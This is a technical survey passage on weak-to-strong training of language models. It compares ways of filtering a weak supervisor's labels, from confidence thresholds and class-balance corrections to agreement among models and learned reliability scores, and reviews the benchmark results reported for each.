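A target of 80% A raises B's score relative to A's by 0.85, which undoes the filter's effect on class balance, while a target of equal shares raises it by 2.23. The adjustment is correct only if the student has fully learned the class shares in the training data. A pretrained student that can already do the task may have learned them less fully, and the adjustment would then push it too far toward B.

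With a target of 80% A, all three corrections restore the supervisor's class shares, including any over-prediction. *Dual-Domain Fusion for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) keeps the same number of confident labels in every class, which relies on the stronger assumption that the true classes are about equal. If A really makes up 80% of the data in the example, an equal quota of 600 labels per class would bias the student toward B by $\ln 4$, or 1.39. That is a larger error than the 0.85 the quota was meant to fix.

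### Correcting the supervisor's class shares

Distribution alignment changes soft labels so that their average moves toward a target. Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *ReMixMatch*, multiply each label's probabilities $q$ by the ratio of target shares $p$ to average predicted shares $\tilde p$, then rescale them to add up to 1:

$$\tilde q_c = \frac{q_c\,p_c/\tilde p_c}{\sum_k q_k\,p_k/\tilde p_k} .$$

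They take the target from the gold-labeled data and average the predictions over the last 128 batches. With a frozen supervisor, one average over the whole dataset would be enough.

If the supervisor's average is 80% A and the true share is 75%, alignment multiplies every label's odds of A by 0.75. A label that was 55% A becomes 48% A, so it changes from an A label to a B label. If we wrongly set the target to 50%, alignment divides the odds by 4, and every label below 80% A ends up as a B label.

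DARP, the method of Kim and colleagues, matches the target exactly while changing the labels as little as possible. It solves

$$\min_{\hat y}\; \sum_m \frac{1}{H(q_m)}\, D_{\text{KL}}(\hat y_m \,\|\, q_m) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_m \hat y_m(c) = M_c ,$$

where $q_m$ is the original soft label, $\hat y_m$ the new one, $H$ the entropy and $M_c$ the true number of examples in class $c$. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far a label has moved. Dividing by the entropy makes confident labels costly to change, so the doubtful ones absorb most of the correction. This works badly if the supervisor's over-prediction is confident.

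DARP needs the true class counts. When the gold-labeled and unlabeled data may differ in their shares, Kim and colleagues estimate the counts from a confusion matrix $C$, whose entry $C_{ij}$ is the rate at which the model predicts class $i$ when the truth is $j$:

$$M = C^{-1}\,\hat M ,$$

where $\hat M$ holds the predicted counts. For the supervisor that recognizes 95% of A and 65% of B, this turns the predicted 8,000 and 2,000 into the correct 7,500 and 2,500.

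Guo and Li object that a model tends to overfit its few gold labels, so its confusion matrix looks nearly perfect on them and doesn't generalize to new data. Kim and colleagues avoid part of this problem by holding out ten gold labels per class, but ten labels give only a rough estimate. A measured rate of 65% on class B would have a standard error of about 15 points. An estimate of 50% would put the number of B examples at about 3,330, and an estimate of 80% at about 2,000.

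Wei, Sohn and colleagues (2021), in *CReST*, leave the labels alone and keep more of the rare ones. Their method retrains the model over several rounds, adding a selection of pseudo-labels each time. If $N_l$ is the number of gold labels in the $l$-th largest of $L$ classes, the share of that class's pseudo-labels it keeps is

$$\mu_l = \left(\frac{N_{L+1-l}}{N_1}\right)^{\alpha} .$$

With two classes, A and B, in the ratio 4 to 1 and $\alpha = 1/3$, CReST keeps every B label and the most confident 63% of the A labels.

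The rule relies on the labels for rare classes being accurate. In one of Wei and colleagues' experiments, the model recognized only 8.4% of the images in the rarest class, but 97.7% of its predictions of that class were correct. If a weak supervisor over-predicted a rare class, many of its labels for that class would be wrong, and CReST would keep them all. The rule can also favor rare classes too strongly. With $\alpha = 1$, recall on the rarest class rose from 55.0% to 71.1% in the later rounds, but it fell sharply on seven of the other nine classes, and average accuracy fell by 3.0 points.

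### How much do the remedies help?

The standard benchmarks remove images from CIFAR-10 to create an imbalance ratio, the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest. *Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning via Label Refinement and Threshold Adjustment* (2024) notes that the ratio typically exceeds 10 in imbalanced settings and reaches 30 in naturally collected data, so the benchmarks are fairly extreme. Wei and colleagues compared several remedies with gold labels for 10% of the images. The test set was balanced:

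| Method | Ratio 50 | Ratio 100 | Ratio 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 80.1% | 67.3% | 59.7% |
| With distribution alignment | 80.2% | 69.7% | 62.0% |
| With logit adjustment | 83.2% | 70.4% | 62.4% |
| With CReST | 83.2% | 74.8% | 63.4% |
| With CReST+ | 84.2% | 78.1% | 67.7% |
| With CReST+ and logit adjustment | 85.6% | 81.2% | 71.9% |

CReST+ adds distribution alignment with a target that becomes more balanced each round. On a slightly different version of the data, with ratios of 50, 100 and 150, DARP improved FixMatch by 2.0 to 4.0 points and CReST+ by 4.4 to 5.9.

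These gains depend on the balanced test set. In one run at a ratio of 100, CReST+ raised recall on the rarest class from 7.2% to 70.8% and lowered recall on the largest from 98.7% to 93.8%. Average recall over the ten classes rose from 64.9% to 79.6%. Judging by these recall figures, accuracy would have fallen from about 92% to 90.5% if the test images had the same class shares as the training images.

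Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when a method assumes the wrong shares. The gold-labeled data had a ratio of 100, while the unlabeled data were balanced, had a ratio of 50, or had a ratio of 100 with the order of the classes reversed:

| Method | Balanced | Ratio 50 | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels only | 58.8% | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| ReMixMatch, shares from the gold labels | 48.3% | 75.1% | 49.0% |
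| ReMixMatch, estimated shares | 85.0% | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| ReMixMatch, estimated shares and DARP | 89.7% | 77.4% | 80.1% |
| FixMatch | 68.9% | 73.9% | 65.5% |
| FixMatch with DARP | 85.4% | 77.3% | 74.9% |

When the assumed shares were badly wrong, ReMixMatch did about 10 points worse than a model that ignored the unlabeled data. It also did much worse than FixMatch, which makes no explicit correction for class shares. ReMixMatch lost about two points when the assumption was only mildly wrong (a ratio of 100 instead of 50). A rough estimate of the shares can therefore be good enough, but copying the shares from another dataset is risky.

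### Evidence from weak-to-strong training

There is very little direct evidence on text, partly because researchers usually balance their datasets first. Burns and colleagues kept equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers to each question. If one class still made up more than 55% of a dataset, they dropped examples from that class until the two were equal. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also keeps equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. So neither paper shows what a single threshold does to a rare class.

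Burns and colleagues also filtered each class separately, so their disappointing results with filtering are unlikely to come from a change in class balance.

The closest evidence is from Liu and colleagues' study of images with imbalanced groups within classes. In Waterbirds, one of their datasets, only 5% of the original training images show a bird against an unusual background. When the supervisor had trained on the imbalanced data and the weakly labeled images were balanced, keeping only the student's most confident examples for retraining removed a larger share of the minority than of the majority. Retraining on those examples still beat retraining on the full set by 4.8 points on average and 8.6 points on the worst group.

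This fits the theory described earlier, because removing minority examples brought their share of the weakly labeled data closer to their share of the supervisor's training data. In the reverse case, with a balanced supervisor and imbalanced weak labels, selection helped less (2.8 points on average and 3.6 on the worst group). So more balance isn't always better, even for the minority. These results may not carry over to fine-tuned language models, because the students were frozen image models with a new final layer and the selection used the student's confidence, not the supervisor's.

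### Tasks without a list of classes

Open-ended tasks, such as solving mathematics problems or writing code, have no fixed list of answers to balance. Burns and colleagues note that their balancing method is practical only with a small number of classes. In open-ended tasks, a filter can instead distort the mix of questions, including their topics, difficulty and length.

The same corrections work if we group the questions and calculate a pass rate for each group. In the mathematics data described earlier, counting and probability problems were about 40% as likely as the average problem to pass the strictest filter. Weighting the problems that pass by the inverse of their group's pass rate would give each counting and probability problem about 2.5 times the average weight. This needs no gold labels, and if the groups are based only on the questions, the supervisor's wrong answers can't distort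 them. But the supervisor probably makes more mistakes on the topics that the filter removes more often, so the extra weight can also amplify errors.

Grouping examples by difficulty is harder than grouping them by topic. Burns and colleagues tried three measures of difficulty: human ratings of chess puzzles, the smallest model that reliably answers a question, and GPT-4's judgments of which of two questions is easier. Finding that smallest model requires gold labels. GPT-4's ratings agreed with other measures better on mathematics than on some language tasks. GPT-4 also tended to rate longer questions as harder, although the extra context can make them easier for a small model. A quota based on its ratings might therefore balance length more than difficulty.

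Their chess experiments with easy training puzzles give some idea of how much imbalance a student can tolerate. When models trained on puzzles rated below 900 or 1200, the gains often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher, but the models got worse at the hardest ones. So a filter that removes some of the harder questions may do little damage, but one that removes all of the hardest could leave the student worse at them than before training.

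## What if the weak supervisor is confidently wrong?

Every filter so far has assumed that the supervisor is less confident when it is wrong. This assumption fails if the supervisor has learned a misleading rule, such as "longer answers are correct", and applies it with confidence. The resulting errors follow a pattern in the input, so the student can learn the pattern too. Filtering by confidence can even make these errors a larger part of the training data.

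Suppose a supervisor labels 10,000 yes-or-no questions, of which 1,000 have a misleading feature. On those, it is 95% confident but wrong 80% of the time. On the other 9,000 it is calibrated, with 95% confidence on half of them and 75% on the other half. We then drop every label with a confidence below 90%:

| | All labels | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 10,000 | 5,500 |
| Errors on ordinary questions | 1,350 | 225 |
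| Errors on misleading questions | 800 | 800 |
| Error rate | 21.5% | 18.6% |
| Systematic errors, as a share of all labels | 8.0% | 14.5% |

The filter lowers the error rate, but it removes only scattered errors, which a student can average out, and leaves every systematic error in place. By the earlier signal formula, the labels on ordinary questions carry as much signal as 4,410 correct labels before filtering and 3,645 after, so the student learns less from them.

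No other threshold would work better, because the misleading labels have the same confidence as the best ordinary ones. Weighting labels by their strength also makes the problem worse, but to a lesser extent, raising systematic errors from 8% to 10% of the total weight.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

Burns and colleagues tested how much the pattern of errors matters while keeping the number of errors fixed. For each dataset, they started from gold labels and flipped enough of them to match a real supervisor's error rate. They chose which labels to flip in five ways:

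- at random
- on the longest prompts
- on the shortest prompts
- on the questions where the strong ceiling model was least confident
- on the questions that the strong ceiling model got right most confidently

The sixth set of labels came from the real supervisor. Burns and colleagues found that PGR differed greatly among the six sets, even though all had the same accuracy. Students often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random, but with the real supervisor's errors they often improved at first and then began to copy the mistakes. They started copying much sooner when the errors were on the longest prompts, a pattern that is easy to learn.

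A simpler experiment separates the two kinds of error. Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a language model's internal features for a set of science questions. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. The student did little better than its supervisor, and agreed with the supervisor's labels much more often than those labels were correct. When the labels were equally accurate but their errors came from random flips, the student did substantially better than its labels.

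They then combined the two by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 features. The student reached roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the flips, which means it averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

In the extreme case, the test described earlier, each prompt contained the weak label and average PGR was near zero. The confidence loss produced a small gain with an uncertainty of 11 points, so it may not have helped overall.

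Real supervisors fall between these extremes. Larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones, which suggests a small model's errors are fairly hard for a large model to imitate. But on reward modeling, when the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often began to fall well before the end of its first pass through the data. The student was probably learning the supervisor's pattern of errors, since it had seen each example at most once and so can't have been memorizing individual labels. Stopping at the best moment, which requires gold labels to identify, would have raised PGR by about 5 points.

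### When the misleading feature is a spurious correlation

A spurious correlation is one between the right answer and a feature that doesn't determine it. Cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so a model can learn to classify the background instead of the animal. Examples with the unusual background are the minority. As described earlier, the student's gain over its supervisor tends to shrink as the share of minority examples differs more between their training sets.

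Let $m_w$ be the minority share of the supervisor's gold-labeled data, $m_s$ that of the weakly labeled data and $m_t$ that of the test data. In the simplest case, weak labels are plentiful and the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways. The theorems of Liu and colleagues then imply that the supervisor's error minus the student's is proportional to

$$(p-1) + D\left[(m_t-m_w)^2-(m_s-m_w)^2\right] .$$

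Here $p-1$ is the number of dimensions the supervisor uses to represent the group, and $D$ measures how far apart the two groups are in that representation. If the supervisor's data are 5% minority and the test data are 50% minority, the second term is about $0.2D$ when the weakly labeled data are also 5% minority and zero when they are balanced. So giving the student more balanced data can reduce its gain.

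The gain can also be negative. If minority examples make up 40% of the supervisor's data and 10% of the student's, the second term is $-0.08D$ on a balanced test. The student does worse than its supervisor whenever $D$ exceeds $12.5(p-1)$, no matter how many weak labels it has.

A fitted line is most accurate near the average of the data it was fitted to. In this simple case, the student can't represent the supervisor's group-specific errors, so it learns their average over its own data. That average error is smallest when the student's data have the same mix of groups as the supervisor's.

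The theory assumes that both models could represent the right answer and that the supervisor errs only because its training data are limited and noisy. It doesn't cover a supervisor that would still be wrong no matter how much data it had.

Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on four image datasets with ten pairings of five pretrained vision models. When the supervisor had trained on balanced data, raising the minority share of the weakly labeled images increased the average-accuracy gain in 36 of 40 cases. When it had trained on imbalanced data, raising the share to 50% reduced the gain in 32 of 40.

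Their remedy is to train the student on all the weak labels, then retrain it on the examples it is most confident about. The retraining uses the supervisor's labels for those examples and generalized cross-entropy, a noise-robust loss. The method needs no group labels.

The table shows the relative improvement in accuracy over ordinary weak-to-strong training. In the "biased supervisor" columns, the supervisor trained on data with the original minority share and the weakly labeled images were balanced. In the "balanced supervisor" columns, it was the other way around.

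| Dataset (correlated features) | Original minority share | Biased supervisor, average | Biased supervisor, worst group | Balanced supervisor, average | Balanced supervisor, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird, background) | 5% | 7.7% | 32.2% | 6.3% | 10.1% |
| BFFHQ (age, gender) | 0.5% | 3.1% | 3.6% | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| BG-COCO (cat or dog, indoors or outdoors) | 5% | 4.5% | 3.7% | 10.5% | 11.8% |
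| ImageNet-9 (object, background) | 0% | 11.2% | – | 12.2% | – |

Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons. On Waterbirds, the remedy's average relative improvement was also 5 to 6 percentage points larger than that of the auxiliary confidence loss.

Selecting confident examples mattered most when the supervisor was biased. It then raised accuracy by 4.0 points, averaged over the four datasets, while the robust loss raised it by only 0.6. With a balanced supervisor, the gains were 3.8 and 2.8 points, respectively.

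When the supervisor is biased, the selection mostly drops minority examples. Nearly all the remaining labels are correct, so the selection avoids the supervisor's mistakes on the minority without correcting them. This probably works only if the student's pretrained features already favor the object over the background, because the student can't tell from majority images alone which of the two determines the answer.

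The remedy also requires tuning. Liu and colleagues searched up to 14 combinations of retained share and loss, and any validation images they used came from a balanced set with gold labels. Without such a set, some of the improvement might be lost.

In the 10,000-question example, the remedy would help if the student was still unsure about the misleading questions after its first round of training. If it had already learned the supervisor's rule, it would be confident on those questions too, and the selection would keep the errors.

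### Comparing different supervisors

Another approach is to keep only the labels on which a second supervisor agrees. For the 1,000 misleading questions in the example, the result depends on whether the same feature misleads both:

| Second supervisor on these questions | Labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time, independent errors | 320 | 160 | 50% |
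| Wrong 80% of the time, independent errors | 680 | 640 | 94% |
| Same answers as the first | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

In the second row, the supervisors' errors are independent given that the question is misleading, but filtering still makes the set of labels worse, because agreement is evidence of an error when both supervisors are usually wrong.

Language models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with up to ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models, even those from different companies.

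Some of this agreement arises because almost any model is likely to choose certain wrong options. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by estimating how likely the other models were to choose each wrong answer. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs still shared more errors than expected. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, their agreement averaged about 0.14, both for pairs whose open-ended answers were most similar in meaning and for those whose answers were least similar.

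Tieman and Markou got more useful results from a different measure, compressing the models' answers together to see how much sequential structure they shared. Shared failure fell from 0.17 for the most similar pairs to 0.09 for the least similar. So it may be possible to choose supervisors with more independent errors, but differences in what they say on other topics are a poor guide. The correction matters less for filtering than for explaining the errors, since a tempting wrong answer gets past an agreement filter whatever the reason for it.

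*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how a larger panel can still fail when its models make the same mistakes. When models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer for 98.4% of questions. Weak models on the panel may account for part of the vote's shortfall.

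Requiring unanimity can work much better. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families agreed on a wrong answer for only 6 of 198 graduate-level GPQA science questions and none of 530 mathematics problems. The paper attributes four of the six errors to conventions or heuristics that the models shared, such as reporting an enthalpy per mole. Adding another similar model is unlikely to reveal such errors.

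Some shared errors have a simpler cause, a preference for particular answer letters. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern came from this letter preference, mainly in one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Rotating the answer options exposes these errors.

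### Using the student's disagreement

The student can act as the second supervisor, as in small-loss selection. The same arithmetic applies, so this helps only if the misleading feature doesn't usually mislead the student too.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much students benefit from making different errors than their supervisors. They trained 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks, using the auxiliary confidence loss. The more similar the two models' predictions were before training, the less the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy, and it weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap.

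They also compared each trained student with its supervisor and with a copy of the student trained on gold labels. Where the supervisor was wrong and the gold-trained copy was right, the student was right 71.9% of the time. It therefore repeated the supervisor's mistake on about 28% of the questions that it could have answered correctly with better labels.

Where the supervisor was right and the gold-trained copy was wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time, so the supervisor's labels gave the student some information it lacked. A student that combined this information perfectly with its own would reach 89.2% accuracy, compared with 86.3% for gold labels alone. A filter that rejects every disagreement would discard many of the labels that make this gain possible.

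Disagreement may also become less informative as models improve. Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even across developers. But they compared models of similar ability, so the trend may not apply to a weak supervisor and a much stronger student. The finding that larger students copy fewer of a small supervisor's errors is some evidence that it doesn't.

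### Auditing the confident labels

The most direct check is to get gold labels for a random sample of the questions whose weak labels pass the filter. A calibrated supervisor would be wrong on about 5 of every 100 labels at 95% confidence. In the example, auditing 100 such labels would turn up about 19 errors, about 15 of them on misleading questions, so someone reading the errors might also recognize the pattern.

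Rare patterns are much harder to find. If only 100 of the 10,000 questions were misleading, the error rate among confident labels would be about 6.5%. Distinguishing that from 5% would take roughly 1,000 gold labels.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, shows how much an audit can reveal. Ding analyzed 265,000 answers from the GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples for each question in each run. On GPQA, a filter that required 80% agreement would have worked very differently for two of the models:

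| Model | Retained share | Accuracy on all questions | Purity after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 59% | 58% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1, answering directly | 77% | 48% | 52% |

The larger model was more consistent, but its consistent answers were hardly more reliable. The prompts differed too, so model size doesn't explain the whole difference. But even with the same direct prompting, the larger model's agreement was a worse guide to its accuracy than the smaller model's.

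Asking the model again would not have revealed most of these errors. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong in every run, even though different people had written the prompts. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found the same problem on a small scale. All three extra samples repeated the error in four of nine cases for a DeepSeek model and two of eight for Claude Sonnet.

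Changing the order of the options revealed more. In a smaller test of 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content across orderings on only 56% of questions, and the mini model's did on 35%. A mistaken belief about the subject would survive reordering, so some of the models' confidence reflected a preference for an option's position.

An audit also depends on the auditor being right. Ding notes that some GPQA questions appear ambiguous or have the wrong official answer, so a few of the apparent errors may be correct. Accepting wrong labels is more dangerous for filtering. If the same feature misleads both the supervisor and the people who check its labels, they will approve its errors, and its confidence will look well calibrated.

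## Does a learned reliability score select better than confidence?

Researchers can use gold labels to train a network that recognizes wrong labels, as well as to audit a filter. The main example is the "trust function" of Uzunoğlu and colleagues, a network trained on the supervisor's activations. Students trained on the labels it scored highest beat students trained on the supervisor's most confident labels in 20 of 21 comparisons. The margin was often small, though, and some of the largest gains on multiple-choice questions may come from training the network on gold labels for the same questions it filtered.

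### How the score works

The method has four steps:

1. The supervisor answers questions from a source dataset that has gold labels.
2. A small network learns to predict which of these answers are correct. Its input is the supervisor's last layer of activations at the final token of the answer.
3. The supervisor labels questions from a target dataset, and the network gives each label a score between 0 and 1.
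4. The student trains on a fixed number of labels with the highest scores.

Scoring takes little extra compute, because the supervisor already computes these activations when it answers. For multiple-choice questions, the network learned from MMLU and filtered five other datasets. For mathematics, it usually learned from MATH and filtered the harder Omni-MATH. For chess, the puzzles it learned from and the puzzles it filtered came from the same collection.

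In tests on chess, the network's AUC, the probability that a correct label scores higher than a wrong one, rose from 0.76 with 100 gold labels to 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. The position of the activations mattered about as much, with AUC falling from 0.96 to 0.74 when the network used activations from the last token of the question instead of the last token of the answer.

### Recovery is not PGR

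As mentioned earlier, Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure progress from the untrained student, not from the supervisor:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{untrained student}}{\text{student trained on gold labels} - \text{untrained student}} .$$

Recovery figures can't be compared with PGR figures, because recovery is lower than PGR when the untrained student is better than its supervisor and higher when the student is worse. In the earlier multiple-choice example, recovery was 48% and PGR was 85%. In chess, where the students started at 0%, OLMo2-7B had a recovery of 78% with the learned score, but its PGR would be 52%.

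The gold-label student trained on gold labels for a random sample the same size as the filtered set, rather than for every available question, so it also isn't a strong ceiling in the usual sense.

### Results at equal training size

Every method in this table selected the same number of examples for a given student. The figures are average accuracies, and "confidence" is the supervisor's average log-probability per token for its own answer:

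| Task | Students | Untrained | Random | Confidence | Agreement | Learned score | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 3 OLMo2 | 60.7% | 64.3% | 64.5% | 65.6% | 68.4% | 68.2% |
| Multiple choice | 5 Qwen3 | 70.1% | 76.3% | 76.4% | 75.8% | 77.7% | 77.9% |
| Mathematics (AIME) | 4 Qwen3 | 16.9% | 24.9% | 25.1% | – | 26.0% | 26.9% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | Llama 3.1 8B | 45.8% | 43.0% | 41.3% | – | 51.1% | 51.7% |
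| Chess | 3 OLMo2 | 0% | 36.7% | 39.2% | – | 40.0% | 48.4% |
| Chess | 5 Qwen3 | 0% | 26.3% | 29.0% | – | 31.7% | 30.2% |

For the most capable student, Qwen3-14B, the differences on multiple-choice questions were small. It scored 86.0% with random selection, 85.7% with confidence, 87.1% with the learned score and 87.0% with gold labels. In chess, it scored 37.5% with confidence and 44.1% with the learned score. Confidence selected better than the learned score only for Qwen3-4B in chess, where the student scored 36.9% with confidence and 35.4% with the learned score.

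The AIME results are hard to interpret. The mathematics students learned by reinforcement, with a reward for matching the weak label, and Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when the rewards are unrelated to correctness. This may be why random selection worked so well there, even with a supervisor that solved only 4% of the test problems. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a Llama student, which should be less prone to this effect. Random and confident labels both made that student worse than it was before training, while the learned score raised its accuracy by 5.3 points. This is probably the best evidence that the score does something confidence can't. (The paper gives this student's recovery as 92.2%, which is actually its PGR. By the formula, recovery is 89.3%.)

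A large enough verifier can select labels about as well as the learned score. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, a reward model for mathematics, selected better labels in one of two comparisons on AIME (23.3% against 22.0%) and slightly worse ones in the other (27.5% against 27.9%). But a developer who already has such a strong verifier has less need for a weak supervisor.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe results as "near-lossless" when a paired test finds no significant difference from gold labels. They used one-sided tests in whichever direction the data favored, which makes significance easier to reach. If we double their p-values to make the tests two-sided, the learned score did significantly better than gold labels in 3 of 21 comparisons, all in chess, and significantly worse in 4. The lack of a significant difference in the other 14 doesn't establish that the two are equal, and the tests don't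 account for variation between training runs.

### Had the network already seen the answers?

The score's AUC was between 0.996 and 1.000 on ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, and between 0.69 and 0.85 on the other two multiple-choice datasets, SciQ and SocialIQA. The near-perfect figures are suspicious, because networks trained on each target dataset's own gold labels had an average AUC of only 0.82.

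Uzunoğlu and colleagues attribute the high AUC to the size of MMLU, which gave the network about 100,000 labeled examples. MMLU itself has far fewer questions, so most of the examples must come from its auxiliary training set, which has 99,842 questions according to TensorFlow's *hendrycks_test*. GitCode's *cais mmlu* dataset card lists ARC and OpenBookQA among the sources of that set, so the network probably learned from gold labels for many of the questions it later filtered.

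This would make the results on those three datasets closer to filtering with gold labels. The gains are indeed larger there. The table shows the learned score's average advantage in points, over all eight students:

| Target datasets | Over random | Over confidence | Over confidence with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| SciQ, SocialIQA | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

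The last column compares the learned score with the supervisor's confidence when its prompt includes five worked examples. On the two datasets with no apparent overlap, this much simpler method did almost as well as the trained network.

Overlap may not explain the whole difference between the rows. Two OLMo2 students on OpenBookQA account for about 40% of the score's total gain over random selection, and one of them did unusually badly with randomly selected labels, falling 11 points below its untrained accuracy. The chess results don't have the overlap problem, because the network learned from a separate set of puzzles.

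### What it means to beat gold labels

In chess, Qwen3-14B did better with the learned score (44.1%) than with gold labels (39.9%), even though about 5% of its filtered labels were officially wrong. The two students trained on different puzzles, so the comparison mixes the quality of the labels with the choice of examples. Two further tests help to separate them. One is the earlier comparison of random puzzles with an easier sample, whose difficulty matched that of the filtered set. The other kept the filtered puzzles but replaced their labels with gold ones:

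| Puzzles | Labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | weak | 22.1% | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Random, matched difficulty | weak | 24.8% | 29.7% | 32.7% | 35.9% |
| Highest-scoring | weak | 25.4% | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
| Highest-scoring | gold | 24.8% | 35.3% | 36.2% | 43.6% |
| Random | gold | 23.0% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 39.9% |

The score strongly favored easy examples in mathematics. For one supervisor, 57% of the selected problems came from the easiest difficulty band, which held 12% of the pool. In chess, the difficulty of the selected examples accounts for 2.7 of the 3.3 points that the smallest student gained over random selection, and 2.7 of the 8.4 points that the 4B student gained. It explains none of the gain for the two larger students.

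Replacing the weak labels with gold ones lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 1.8 points. Only 4.7% of the labels changed, and many of the originals may have been good moves. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues used a chess engine to check retained moves that the dataset marked as wrong, 66% led to checkmate. The share of correct labels in the filtered set is therefore probably higher than the official 95%.

The 14B student's lead over random gold labels falls from 4.2 to 3.7 points after relabeling, so most of it comes from the choice of puzzles. Someone with gold labels for the whole pool could have made the same choice. The 8B student's lead is only one point, and relabeling turns it into a small deficit. We don't know what makes the selected puzzles better for the 14B student. Their gradients point in more similar directions than those of other selections, but this doesn't show that the similarity caused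 the gain.

Training the network also requires gold labels. In chess, it probably learned from about 50,000 of them, as many as the gold-label student trained on. OLMo2-7B scored 52.9% with gold labels and 41.2% with the learned score, so with that many gold puzzles, it would have been better to train this student on them directly. For Qwen3-14B, using them to train the network worked better.

Filtering also helped when each student became the next supervisor. Qwen3-14B scored 48.2% at the end of a chain that started with Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 44.1% when Qwen3-0.6B supervised it directly. With random selection, the chain raised the score only from 38.1% to 39.1%. But each new supervisor has different activations, so each stage presumably requires gold labels to train a new network.

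### When the task changes

A network trained on chess and applied to multiple-choice questions had an AUC of 0.556, barely better than chance. But its calibration error was only 0.03, so it would have looked reliable to anyone who checked calibration alone.

A learned reliability score may fail on new kinds of questions even when the answer format stays the same. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took the average difference between a model's activations for correct and wrong answers to 50 questions, then scored new answers by how far their activations lay along that direction. This detected correct answers better than log-probability did, with an AUC of 0.693 against 0.578. A direction learned from the science questions in ARC also worked on related MMLU subjects, but it failed on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, even though the method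 chose among listed answers in both cases.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with linear classifiers on seven datasets. The classifiers transferred among three sets of factual questions but generally not to biology or mathematics. Training on all the other datasets together didn't fix this. A learned score is therefore most useful when gold labels exist for a closely related task, which may not be true of the tasks that motivate weak-to-strong training.

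It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from the activations, since the confidence baselines were not trained on gold labels. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, made a fairer comparison on cybersecurity questions. They first trained a classifier on the question, the answer, token probabilities and agreement among samples, then added activations. This raised AUC by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions, but by less than 0.005 when the model had to recall identifiers, where the classifier without activations was already nearly perfect. Activations contain extra information, but a classifier trained on outputs alone might provide much of the benefit.

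### Predicting what the student knows

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* predicts whether the student already knows the answer. The student, Qwen-14B, answers ARC questions, and gold labels show which answers are correct. It then learns to predict from a question alone whether it will answer correctly. On the target task, it trains on its own answer when this predicted probability is above 0.8, and otherwise on the weak label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions. With Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, PGR rose from 45% to 71% on SciQ, from 18% to 41% on BoolQ and from 21% to 45% on CosmosQA, and accuracy rose by about 2.5 points on each. The predictor was much less reliable on mathematics. Its AUC on GSM8K was 0.48 after training on ARC, slightly worse than chance, and only 0.69 after training on GSM8K itself.

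Much of the improvement comes from the extra training on ARC rather than from selection. In a control, the student learned the same prediction task from ARC but still trained on every weak label, and PGR reached 64% on SciQ, 33% on BoolQ and 30% on CosmosQA. The extra training thus accounts for about three-quarters of the gain on SciQ, two-thirds on BoolQ and a third on CosmosQA. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report no similar control for multiple-choice questions, such as a student trained on the MMLU gold labels and randomly chosen weak labels.

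## Does filtering an AI judge's preferences by margin help?

Most of the labels discussed so far name a right answer. Chatbot training often uses another kind of weak label, in which an AI judge compares two answers to a prompt and picks the better one. The strength of its preference is called the margin. Dropping pairs with small margins usually helps, even if the judge is weaker than the model being trained. But the pairs with the largest margins aren't always the most useful, and some of the reported gains come from longer answers.

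### From a verdict to a margin

If a judge reads both answers and picks one, its margin is the difference between the log-probabilities it assigns to the two choices. If it scores each answer separately, the margin is the difference in scores. Researchers can also ask the judge several times and use the difference in votes.

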